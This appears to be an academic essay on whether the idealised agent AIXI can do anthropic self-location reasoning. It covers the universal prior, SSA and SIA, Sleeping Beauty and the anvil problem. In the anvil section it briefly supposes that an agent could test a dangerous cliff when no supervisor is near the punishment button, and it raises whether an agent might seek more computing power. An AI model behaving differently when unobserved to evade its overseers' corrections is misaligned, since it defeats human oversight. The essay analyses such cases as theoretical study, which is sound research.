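# Can AIXI reason about its own place in the world? Anthropic reasoning in universal Bayesian agents

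## AIXI, the universal prior and the basic puzzles of self-location

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, to answer how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in an environment it initially knows nothing about. The agent considers every computable environment it could be in and gives simpler ones more weight. It discards those that its experience contradicts and picks the action that has the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer can do these calculations exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best understood upper bound on machine intelligence.

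Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist where and when they do. Much of it concerns self-location, the question of which observer one is in a given world, or which place or time one occupies. A person can know every physical fact about a building and still not know which of two identical rooms she is sitting in. How she handles that uncertainty can change her beliefs about ordinary matters, such as how a coin landed, and philosophers disagree about the right way to handle it.

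AIXI's definition refers to programs, actions and inputs, but not to observers. Critics argue that the agent is outside the world it models and so cannot reason about which observer it is. To assess this criticism, we need a precise description of the agent and of the self-location puzzles it would face.

### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and its environment take turns, exchanging only actions and percepts. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives limb movements as an example of actions and camera images as an example of observations; in chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

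The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. AIXI keeps all of it and has no other source of information about the world or itself.

### A prior over all programs

A Bayesian agent needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. AIXI uses the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for the simpler task of predicting a sequence of symbols without acting.

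Take a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program, and feed it bits from a fair coin. Most of the resulting programs are junk, but some print something. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. Since a particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the formula, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write it in slightly different symbols, is

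$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand. Short programs therefore carry most of the weight, which makes the old preference for simple explanations precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff induction predicts by Bayesian updating with $M$ as the prior.

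The universal prior's dependence on the choice of $U$ is a weakness. Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has a fixed interpreter program, so changing the machine changes weights by at most a constant factor. Genewein and colleagues observe that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. A 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. Enough data will outweigh even that factor if the data can distinguish between two hypotheses, but otherwise the factor remains.

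AIXI needs a prior over environments that respond to what it does. Its programs accordingly read the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output, much as a chess program reads a move and prints a reply. They must also be chronological, meaning that the percept at time $t$ may depend on actions up to $t$ and on none after it. Write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent performs $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The universal mixture is then

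$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu\approx 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Hutter proved in the 2000 paper that this sum over probabilistic environments agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over deterministic programs weighted by length. So random environments need no separate treatment.

Actions stand to the right of the double bar as given inputs, so the agent's choice of action doesn't shift weight between environments. Only the resulting percept can do that. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with an agent that puts the universal prior over actions and percepts together, for which a hypothesis that predicted the action well gains weight as soon as the agent acts.

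### Semimeasures

Some programs print a few symbols and then run on for ever in silence. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance, so they stay in the mixture, and the probabilities of the possible next symbols can then add up to less than 1. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that permits this shortfall. For every string $x$ it satisfies

$$\nu(x)\ \ge\ \sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the symbols that could come next. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at $x$.

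One common interpretation is that the loss is the chance that the sequence ends there, which for an agent amounts to a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it equally natural to interpret the loss as ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of dying. The standard value calculation nevertheless treats it as a chance of death, because it counts rewards after the end as zero. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent avoids the larger reward.

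Solomonoff normalisation instead rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. This removes the shortfall, and with it any chance that the sequence ends.

### Updating and planning

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each environment after the history so far:

$$w_\nu(\text{history})=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.$$

A deterministic program is eliminated unless it reproduces every percept in the history, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose only two programs remain, one 100 bits long and the other 103. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the agent gives the shorter one a probability of 8/9. If their predictions for the next percept differ, that percept eliminates one of them, but the ratio stays at 8 to 1 forever if their predictions never differ.

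To choose an action AIXI looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, cycle $m$. Hutter's one-line definition is

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The first $k-1$ of those percepts are the agent's actual past, so programs that conflict with the history contribute nothing. Each remaining program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The sum multiplies the bracketed term, the total reward from now to the end. To the left, each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each $\max_a$ represents the agent then taking the best action available. The $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the present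 action with the highest resulting value. Hutter compares the procedure to minimax search in games, with averages in place of the opponent's replies. The weights in the last sum do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same total would leave the best action unchanged.

Versions with no fixed lifetime replace the plain sum of rewards with a discounted one, in which distant rewards count for less.

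### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees about prediction rest on a property called dominance. The mixture contains the true environment $\mu$ as one of its terms, and the other terms cannot be negative, so

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w_\mu\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the main result from this in a few lines. Let the true environment be deterministic, with output $\alpha$ and prior weight $w$. By dominance, the probability that the mixture assigns to the first $n$ symbols of $\alpha$ never falls below $w$, however large $n$ grows. That probability is also the product of all the one-step predictions along the way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since $1-p\le-\ln p$,

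$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\big)\ \le\ \ln\frac1w.$$

The left side adds up how far each prediction fell short of certainty about the actual next symbol. For an environment with weight $2^{-1000}$, this total is at most about 693 over an infinite future, so the shortfalls must shrink towards zero. For random environments, $\ln(1/w)$ instead bounds the expected total squared distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

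The same argument applies to an agent that acts. Once its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is fixed, the agent and environment together generate a single stream of symbols, which an outside observer could predict by ordinary sequence prediction. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses this argument to show that a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the truth, with probability 1, along the history that its own policy produces.

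The guarantee does not extend beyond that path. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but may never learn the value of those it avoids. If its prior gives heavy weight to a world in which pressing a certain button brings permanent misery, it may never press the button and never find out otherwise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states more generally that some universal priors are so bad that AIXI never converges to acting optimally. AIXI is still optimal in a narrower sense, since no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

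An agent can also predict well without a true picture of the world. *Exploration Potential* (2016) makes this point for learning agents in general. Two programs may describe different universes but output the same percepts along the agent's actual path. No amount of experience can then distinguish them, so their relative odds depend only on the prior. Hypotheses about self-location often can't be distinguished for this reason.

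All of these results assume unlimited computation. A function is limit computable if some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not even limit computable under the usual definition of value over an infinite horizon. This is partly because no such program can reliably determine whether two actions have exactly equal value. The usual definition also makes the agent condition on surviving for ever. An agent that uses a step-by-step definition of value, and accepts actions within a small margin of the best value, is limit computable. Incomputability also affects self-knowledge, because the mixture contains only environments that a program can at least approximate, so AIXI itself cannot be part of any of them.

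### Selection effects and centred worlds

Anthropic reasoning starts from the ordinary point that the way we collect evidence can bias it. A net that cannot hold fish shorter than 20 cm catches only longer ones, so the catch provides no information about the smallest fish in the lake. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) uses this example to introduce a filter that no instrument can remove, the requirement that somebody be there to have the evidence. The resulting bias is called an observer selection effect.

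His main example is life on Earth. Intelligent observers will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet whether such life is common or extremely rare, so long as it arises somewhere. The finding therefore does not favour either hypothesis. Contacting every other civilisation to ask whether life had evolved on its planet too would not help, because all of them would say yes. However, the existence of even one observer does count against the hypothesis that life is so rare that it would probably have arisen nowhere.

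To work with such evidence, philosophers use centred worlds, which distinguish more possibilities than "ways the world might be". *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) defines a centred world as a triple of a possible world, an individual in it and a time. Bostrom's example of Mr. Amnesiac shows why the last two entries matter. Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists, and he spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2. He cannot retain memories, but posters in both rooms explain the arrangement. He knows which world he is in but not the time or which room he is in, and a credence (a degree of belief) of 2/3 in being in Room 1 seems reasonable.

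### Two rules for counting observers

How should credences over centred worlds bear on credences over worlds? Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* frames the debate around two rules.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes the procedure as starting with a prior based only on physical considerations, then updating on being the particular observer you are, as though you had been picked at random from the class. A strong version samples observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life, so it also covers uncertainty about time.

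The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that you should take your existence as evidence that the number of observers is "more likely to be large than ...", as Neal (2006) puts it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

A little notation makes the difference plain. For a world $W$ with prior probability $P(W)$, let $N$ be the number of observers in your reference class and $n$ the number in exactly your situation, with all the evidence you have. Then

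$$\text{SSA: } P(W)\cdot\frac{n}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{SIA: } P(W)\cdot N\cdot\frac{n}{N}=P(W)\cdot n,$$

and dividing by the total over all worlds turns these into probabilities. The reference class cancels out of SIA, provided it is wide enough to include everyone in your situation. It does not cancel out of SSA, and SSA's answers can change with it.

### The incubator

In Bostrom's incubator puzzle, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one observer, who has a black beard. On tails it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. Everyone knows the arrangement. The rooms are dark for the first hour, then the lights come on and each observer can see his own beard.

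In the dark, everyone who exists is in the same situation, so $n=N$ in both worlds. SSA leaves heads at 1/2, while SIA weights heads to tails 1 to 2 and gives heads 1/3. When the light comes on, you see a black beard, so you are the observer who exists whichever way the coin fell. Under SSA, tails loses half its weight because only one of its two observers sees what you see, so the odds become 2 to 1 and heads rises to 2/3. Each world now has exactly one observer in your situation, so SIA weights the worlds equally and heads returns to 1/2.

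The SSA figure of 2/3 depends on putting all the observers, in the dark and in the light, in one reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom proposes that observer-moments with importantly different information may belong in different classes. The observer who has just seen a black beard would then form a class of his own, so $n$ and $N$ would both be 1 and the probability of heads would stay at 1/2. This avoids the odd result that a fair coin looks biased towards the outcome with fewer people, but the choice of class needs its own defence.

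In every puzzle here, heads means one copy or one waking, and tails means two. Some sources reverse the coin. Bostrom's chapter, for example, has two observers on heads, so its probability of 1/3 for heads after an observer learns his beard is black is the same result as the 2/3 above.

### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

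Beauty is a single observer whether the coin lands heads or tails, so there are no other observers to sample among, and the strong version of SSA applies instead. Its results match those in the incubator case, with wakings in place of people. If her reference class is all the wakings in her world, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. SIA, counting wakings, gives 1/3 and then 1/2.

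The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. Over many repetitions, a third of all wakings follow heads. He also noted that the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking. If Beauty were then told that it is Monday, she would be judging a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and 1/2 looks like the only sensible answer. Working backwards from there gives 1/3 on waking. David Lewis replied in 2001 that waking teaches Beauty nothing relevant, because she always knew she would wake at least once. He concluded that her credence should stay at its Sunday value of 1/2, and he accepted that it should then rise to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. Double halfers argue for 1/2 both on waking and after she learns the day.

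The dispute continues, though according to Ackermans most published positions are thirder. In his new argument against Lewis's view, Beauty dreams lucidly on both mornings. While dreaming, she has four possibilities open, heads or tails on Monday or Tuesday, and can plausibly give each 1/4. Waking rules out heads on Tuesday, so the remaining three get 1/3 each. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also supports 1/3, arguing that being awake gives Beauty new information. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2. He objects that the frequency argument should count experiments rather than wakings, and that with Elga's Monday-night toss, Beauty knows the coin is still untossed, which she doesn't know in the original story. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) describes the dispute as unsettled and notes that some people think the question is ill-posed.

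The thirders' case seems stronger on the original wording, since Lewis's position requires Beauty to bet at 2 to 1 on the future toss of a fair coin. Zhang's reply blocks the inference from one version of the experiment to the other, but it does not make that bet seem more reasonable in the version where the coin is tossed later.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The case against SIA comes from another of Bostrom's thought experiments, which *Is Many Likelier than Few* quotes and calls the best litmus test for ideas of this kind. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2, and their other evidence favors neither. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. The physicists are planning an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher says it is unnecessary because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely, since there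 are so many more people one could be.

This speech's reasoning is correct under SIA. With equal priors, the ratio of the theories' posterior probabilities is the ratio of their values of $n$. SSA favors neither theory, as *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) points out, because a larger population does not by itself change the fraction of observers in our situation.

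| Puzzle | What you know | Quantity | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator | Lights off | Probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Incubator | You have the black beard | Probability of heads | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sleeping Beauty | You are awake | Probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sleeping Beauty | It is Monday | Probability of heads | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Presumptuous philosopher | You exist | Odds of T2 against T1 | 1 to 1 | A trillion to 1 |

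The SSA column assumes the widest reference class in each case.

Bostrom takes the philosopher's speech as a reason to reject SIA. But the speech uses the same arithmetic as the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty, with a trillion in place of two, and many people who find the speech absurd find the thirder's answer obvious. Neal points out that Sleeping Beauty arguably pushes one towards SIA, which then leads to the philosopher's conclusion, but that without SIA it is hard to refute the Doomsday argument decisively. According to that argument, one's early place in human history is evidence that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. This is the same step as SSA's move from 1/2 to 2/3 in the incubator, where learning that you are the observer who exists in either case counts against there being another.

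## The objection that AIXI cannot find itself in the world

AIXI's critics doubt that it can address any puzzle of self-location, because its definition separates the agent from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept this description and call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. The dispute is over how much harm the separation does.

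*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI's inability to find itself in the world matters a great deal. The piece is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and takes many of its arguments from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bensinger and Yudkowsky both blame Solomonoff induction. It gives more weight to shorter programs that output the agent's percepts, so the agent in effect looks for the simplest machine that would send it this data. Bensinger would prefer an agent that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which something with this data is likely to exist.

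People seem to reason about themselves in the second way. Someone who has seen others die or suffer brain damage concludes that the same could happen to her, because she takes herself to be one mind among many. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot draw that conclusion, since none of its hypotheses puts AIXI in the same class as the agents it observes. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that AIXI can consider every way the physical world might be, but not every indexical hypothesis about who, where or when it is in that world.

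His alternative is to give the agent bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states go with which of its experiences. AIXI has a single fixed bridge, which equates its experience with whatever the program prints. He concedes that his proposal is still informal and could turn out to have worse flaws.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, build a similar objection around two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her choices are facts about it. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant's concern is that AIXI succeeds by being far larger than the world it has to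 learn about, which no embedded agent can be. This is a different objection from saying that AIXI needs too much computing power to run.

Emmy faces a different problem, which the critics illustrate with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Alexei can compare the two by feeding each choice into the game. An agent that models itself as part of the world may already know that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero, and calculating the expected value of the ten means dividing zero by zero. In one of the critics' examples, an agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it searches long enough, it always takes the five, because it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. That statement is vacuously true because the agent never takes the ten, and the agent never takes the ten because of the proof. AIXI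 avoids this problem because its actions are inputs, so the separation between agent and world that the critics want to remove also keeps its choices well defined.

### Three claims that critics run together

Critics who say that AIXI cannot find itself in the world usually have three claims in mind. Demski and Garrabrant list the corresponding problems separately: naturalized induction (learning a model of a world that includes oneself), realizability (having the true world among one's hypotheses) and anthropic reasoning.

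One claim is that none of AIXI's hypotheses contains a marked "me". This is true by definition, since a hypothesis is a program that turns actions into percepts, and no part of it is labeled as the agent. The missing label would harm prediction only if two situations led to different percepts and AIXI had no way to tell them apart. But if waking in Room 1 leads to different percepts from waking in Room 2, one program prints the first stream and another prints the second. A program can also simulate the whole building and then output the percepts from one of the rooms, in which case the instruction that selects the room, called the pointer, serves as the missing "me".

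Action is the harder case because a real agent's choices are produced by its physical body. A reader of Bensinger's dialogue pointed out that some programs in the mixture use AIXI's next action, ignore all its later ones and pass control to an agent simulated inside the world. If the next action wrecks that agent's body, such a program can predict low rewards from then on. So AIXI can represent a good deal of what having a body involves, and the criticism has to be about the weight the mixture gives such programs. Bensinger makes a similar point about programs that simulate experts on AIXI. He says they are in the hypothesis space but doubts that they get a reasonable prior probability.

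It is also unclear whether a better agent would need a marked "me". Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, made this argument in the comments on Bensinger's previous post, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*. A decision algorithm's output is a logical fact, and logical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for counterexamples will ever find one. An agent could therefore consider what would follow, in every universe it cares about, if its algorithm gave output X on input Y. This would cover every machine running the algorithm, so the agent would not need to identify which one it is. Yudkowsky answered that this leaves open which prior over universes to use, how to recognise a process equivalent to oneself inside one of them, and what to do when the agent adds a new sensor. Wei Dai agreed about the prior but did not see why the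 sensors were a problem.

Another claim, which follows from Leike and Hutter's proofs, is that no computable hypothesis contains an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, has a similar problem. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, but it needs roughly $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle itself, so it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

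Despite this, the usual guarantee on AIXI's predictions holds if the rest of the world is computable given the agent's actions. The environments in AIXI's mixture receive its choices as input, so they only have to compute the response to each choice, and the true environment is then in the mixture. The guarantee fails when the percepts depend on something that no program can compute, such as the moves of a second exact AIXI playing chess against it, or AIXI's own inner workings when somebody is reading its memory.

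Even then, Demski and Garrabrant note, the agent predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. But it loses any assurance about hidden variables. Its probabilities may oscillate forever, and its beliefs about what causes its percepts may be badly wrong. An observer's location is a hidden variable, so incomputability could make the agent worse at locating itself while barely affecting its predictions. Reflective oracles remove the mismatch by letting the agent and its hypotheses use the same kind of machine.

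The remaining claim is that no term in AIXI's formula counts observers. This too is true by definition, since nothing in the formula corresponds to the $n$ and $N$ of SSA and SIA. But an agent can have an answer to an anthropic puzzle without counting anybody. In the incubator, before the lights come on, what is the probability of seeing a black beard? With everyone in one reference class, SSA gives

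$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34,$$

and SIA gives

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23.$$

Any agent that predicts its next percept must assign it a probability, and AIXI derives that probability from the lengths of programs. The missing term's absence would harm prediction only if the correct probability depended on the number of observers and the program lengths gave a different probability.

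Copies can also affect how an agent should act. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, which run the same code and have had the same experiences. The question is whether the first should act as though her decision controls both. In AIXI's formula, only its own action varies, and the behaviour of any copy is part of the environment's response. AIXI could therefore get less reward in games where copies do better by choosing alike.

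### The anvil problem

The anvil problem is the standard test of whether the objection matters in practice. An agent built on AIXI's principles runs on a computer inside a robot, with an anvil nearby. Will the agent drop the anvil on its own computer to see what happens?

The worry comes from AIXI's planning formula, which takes a maximum over actions at every future cycle. This assumes that the same calculation, applied to an undamaged record of the past, will still determine the agent's actions. AIXI therefore assigns zero probability to anything in the world changing how it chooses. In Bensinger's example, a volcano harms a machine by destroying it, not by sending bad data to its sensors, and AIXI has no direct way to represent that destruction.

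What the agent would expect instead depends on its history. If it has only ever seen the laboratory, it will probably predict that it will keep seeing the laboratory. Bensinger suggests that if grit on the camera lens has blurred its view before, the agent might predict that smashing the camera will let it see more clearly.

Xia proposes several repairs, including a sensor that sweeps over the computer's transistors and reports their states, so that the agent can learn how its body relates to its thinking. Bensinger replies that predicting the sensor's reports accurately would not change the agent's planning formula, so the agent would still assume its memories will be intact when it next acts.

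Xia also suggests punishing the agent slightly more with each step towards a cliff. Bensinger raises three objections. The agent learns to avoid what its programmers recognise as dangerous, so it may not learn to avoid unfamiliar dangers. It may still give some weight to a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out. It may also notice that the punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and so test the cliff when nobody is there.

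These are real difficulties for training by reward, but they don't show that AIXI must drop the anvil. AIXI can give zero probability to "something will alter the way I choose" without giving zero probability to "nothing good will follow this action". A program can predict that after the anvil falls the screen stays dark and the reward stays at zero, whatever the agent does. AIXI will avoid the anvil if such programs have enough weight. Bensinger argues that they won't, because a program that breaks a long pattern of varied percepts is longer than one that continues it. He applies the same argument to programs in which the percepts end permanently, though Wyeth notes that a program that stops producing percepts forever can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

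The dispute then depends on what the agent could learn before its first fatal experiment. Bensinger accepts this, and wrote in the comments that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually develops one.

His readers offered cases in which it might. In one, the agent runs on several synchronised computers in different cities. When one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city, so it can learn what it loses through destruction without dying. In another, several bounded AIXIs share a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that let each read the others' percepts. The shortest program that accounts for all this data may model every machine in the room with the same rules, including the one whose percepts it predicts. When an anvil hits one machine and its data turns to garbage, the others have a reason to avoid anvils. Someone objected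 that the destruction of one machine never ends another's percepts, so to the survivor it is just one more percept. That is true, but ordinary induction can supply a short rule that covers both machines, even if the survivor has never experienced an ending. It is uncertain whether a bounded agent would find that rule in time.

Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, according to his co-author Cole Wyeth, who reported the conversation in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue. An agent with a camera sees its own limbs carry out its actions, much as a person sees her hand holding the pen. It can build a model of its hardware from these observations, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

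Wyeth adds that humans lived as dualists for thousands of years before materialism became common, and mostly got by. This is only partly reassuring, because pain keeps people away from many injuries whatever they believe about the soul, and people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly. One of Bensinger's readers remarked that his children would have dropped the equivalent of an anvil on themselves by now if their parents had not been watching. So a mistaken theory of the self seems survivable when people have pain, supervision and a reasonably safe childhood to protect them. An engineer would have to give AIXI something similar, and Wyeth agrees that some such protection would be wise.

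### When something overrides the agent's actions

Wyeth's more technical reply starts from a gap in AIXI's definition. The formula specifies what the agent does only after histories that its own choices could have produced. This leaves open what it does after an off-policy history, which contains an action the agent would never have chosen, as might happen if engineers put electrodes into its hardware.

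The obvious extension accepts the recorded action as given and plans as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a game badly and then being handed the controller. The friend's mistakes provide no information about the rules of the game, so the agent learns nothing about the link between its hardware and its choices.

His alternative ignores the recorded actions and recomputes what AIXI would have done at each step, given the percepts:

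$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AIXI}}$ is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent then plans as though $a^*_1,a^*_2,\ldots$ were its past actions.

Suppose AIXI would have moved its arm left, but an electrode makes the arm go right and the reward is zero. The first version of the agent records that it moved right and got zero reward. The second records that it chose left, saw the arm go right and got zero reward. If this mismatch between choice and movement happens only when a current flows through a certain part of the computer, the second agent has evidence that its control over the arm depends on that part.

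Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ the rule, possibly random, by which the world changes the actions the agent chooses into the ones it performs. Wyeth proved that the modified agent, with $f$ interfering, has the same expected reward in $\mu$ as an ordinary AIXI has without interference in an environment $\mu_f$ whose rules include the interference. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is one more environment in the mixture, so the agent can learn about damage to its hardware as it learns any other fact about the world.

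The rest of his argument is informal. Before engineers give the agent strong limbs, they let it learn physics, and they interfere harmlessly with its hardware. The agent comes to favour hypotheses in which this interference follows physical law. Under those hypotheses, a falling anvil could interfere with the hardware permanently, possibly leaving the agent with zero reward forever, so the agent leaves the anvil alone.

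This seems to be a good answer to the anvil problem for an agent with careful teachers, and it never requires AIXI to represent itself as a physical object. It has limits, some of which Wyeth points out. The argument assumes a very good approximation to AIXI. A weaker one that later receives more computing power might classify its earlier poor choices as interference, and Wyeth could not prove whether that would lead it to seek more computing power. The agent learns about its body only through disturbances to its performance, and it may not be able to infer that it is part of the world just from seeing that computers exist. Wyeth also thinks this agent inherently cannot do anthropic reasoning, though he isn't sure whether that is a practical problem or only a philosophical objection.

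In January 2025 he published replies to nearly every standard criticism of AIXI. He originally described these replies as rebuttals, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now holds that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. Formal work has been scarce, and Wyeth and Hutter observe that writers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct embedded version of AIXI fails. That version has a prior over whole histories of actions and percepts, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes it as a way to expose failures of embeddedness rather than as a proposed solution.

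### Existential despair

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) is more specific than most other criticisms. He thinks the anvil problem is mild compared with what would happen if an agent like AIXI came to understand physics.

He imagines an agent A that approximates AIXI on a physical computer. The computer sits in an indestructible box with an input wire and an output wire. The universe has simple laws and a simple starting state, both of which A can discover. He supposes that specifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits beyond a full description of the universe. He compares two programs that A might use to explain its percepts. In Model 1, A's actions go onto the output wire and everything else follows physical law. In Model 2, A's actions play no role, and physical law determines everything, including the computer and therefore the signals on the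 output wire.

Model 2 is shorter than Model 1 because it doesn't need instructions for putting A's actions onto the wire. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 about $2^{10000}$ times the weight. No percept can change those odds, because the two models make identical predictions for the actions that A actually takes.

This might look harmless, since a model that ignores A's actions cannot favour one action over another. The difference in value between actions $a$ and $b$ is

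$$V(a)-V(b)=\sum_i w_i\,\big[V_i(a)-V_i(b)\big],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$ and $V_i$ is the value that an action has in it. Model 2 contributes zero, which would leave Model 1 in charge if there were no others. But there are many models of intermediate length. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, ignores A's actions unless A outputs a particular string of 19 bits, and then delivers a large reward. If it is 100 bits longer than Model 2, it has $2^{9900}$ times the weight of Model 1. A will output the string, get no reward and move on to the next string. Its behaviour will depend on a huge collection of arbitrary models, so Christiano expects it to be erratic.

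Some readers replied that the silly models should cancel out, since for every program that rewards a given string there is another that penalises it. They would cancel if each pair matched exactly, but a program one bit longer than its opposite has only half the weight. Half of the shorter program's effect would then remain, and half the effect of a Model 3 still swamps Model 1. Christiano considers an exact cancellation outlandishly unlikely.

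Wyeth answers that programs receive AIXI's actions as input, so they need no extra length to account for them. When AIXI sees its limbs do what it chose, a program can explain the movement by the recorded choice, and Wyeth holds that this is always simpler than a physical explanation. On his account, the despair argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be overridden and to agents that apply Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together. He adds that even if AIXI gave some probability to the environment computing its actions, this possibility would not affect how it compares actions.

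The last point is right about Model 2 but does not deal with Model 3. Nor does receiving the actions as input remove the 10,000 bits on its own, because Christiano counts those bits for Model 1's wiring, not for the actions. The input does change how the evidence bears on the two models, since Model 2 has to work out every action that shows up in the percepts, while Model 1 is given it. No program can compute exact AIXI's choices in general, so for the ideal agent a Model 2 would remain consistent with the percepts only if it happened to match the choices AIXI actually made. For a physical approximation, each bit of an action that the physical model leaves to chance, and that the agent then sees itself perform, doubles the odds in favour of Model 1. Ten thousand such bits would cancel Model 1's initial disadvantage.

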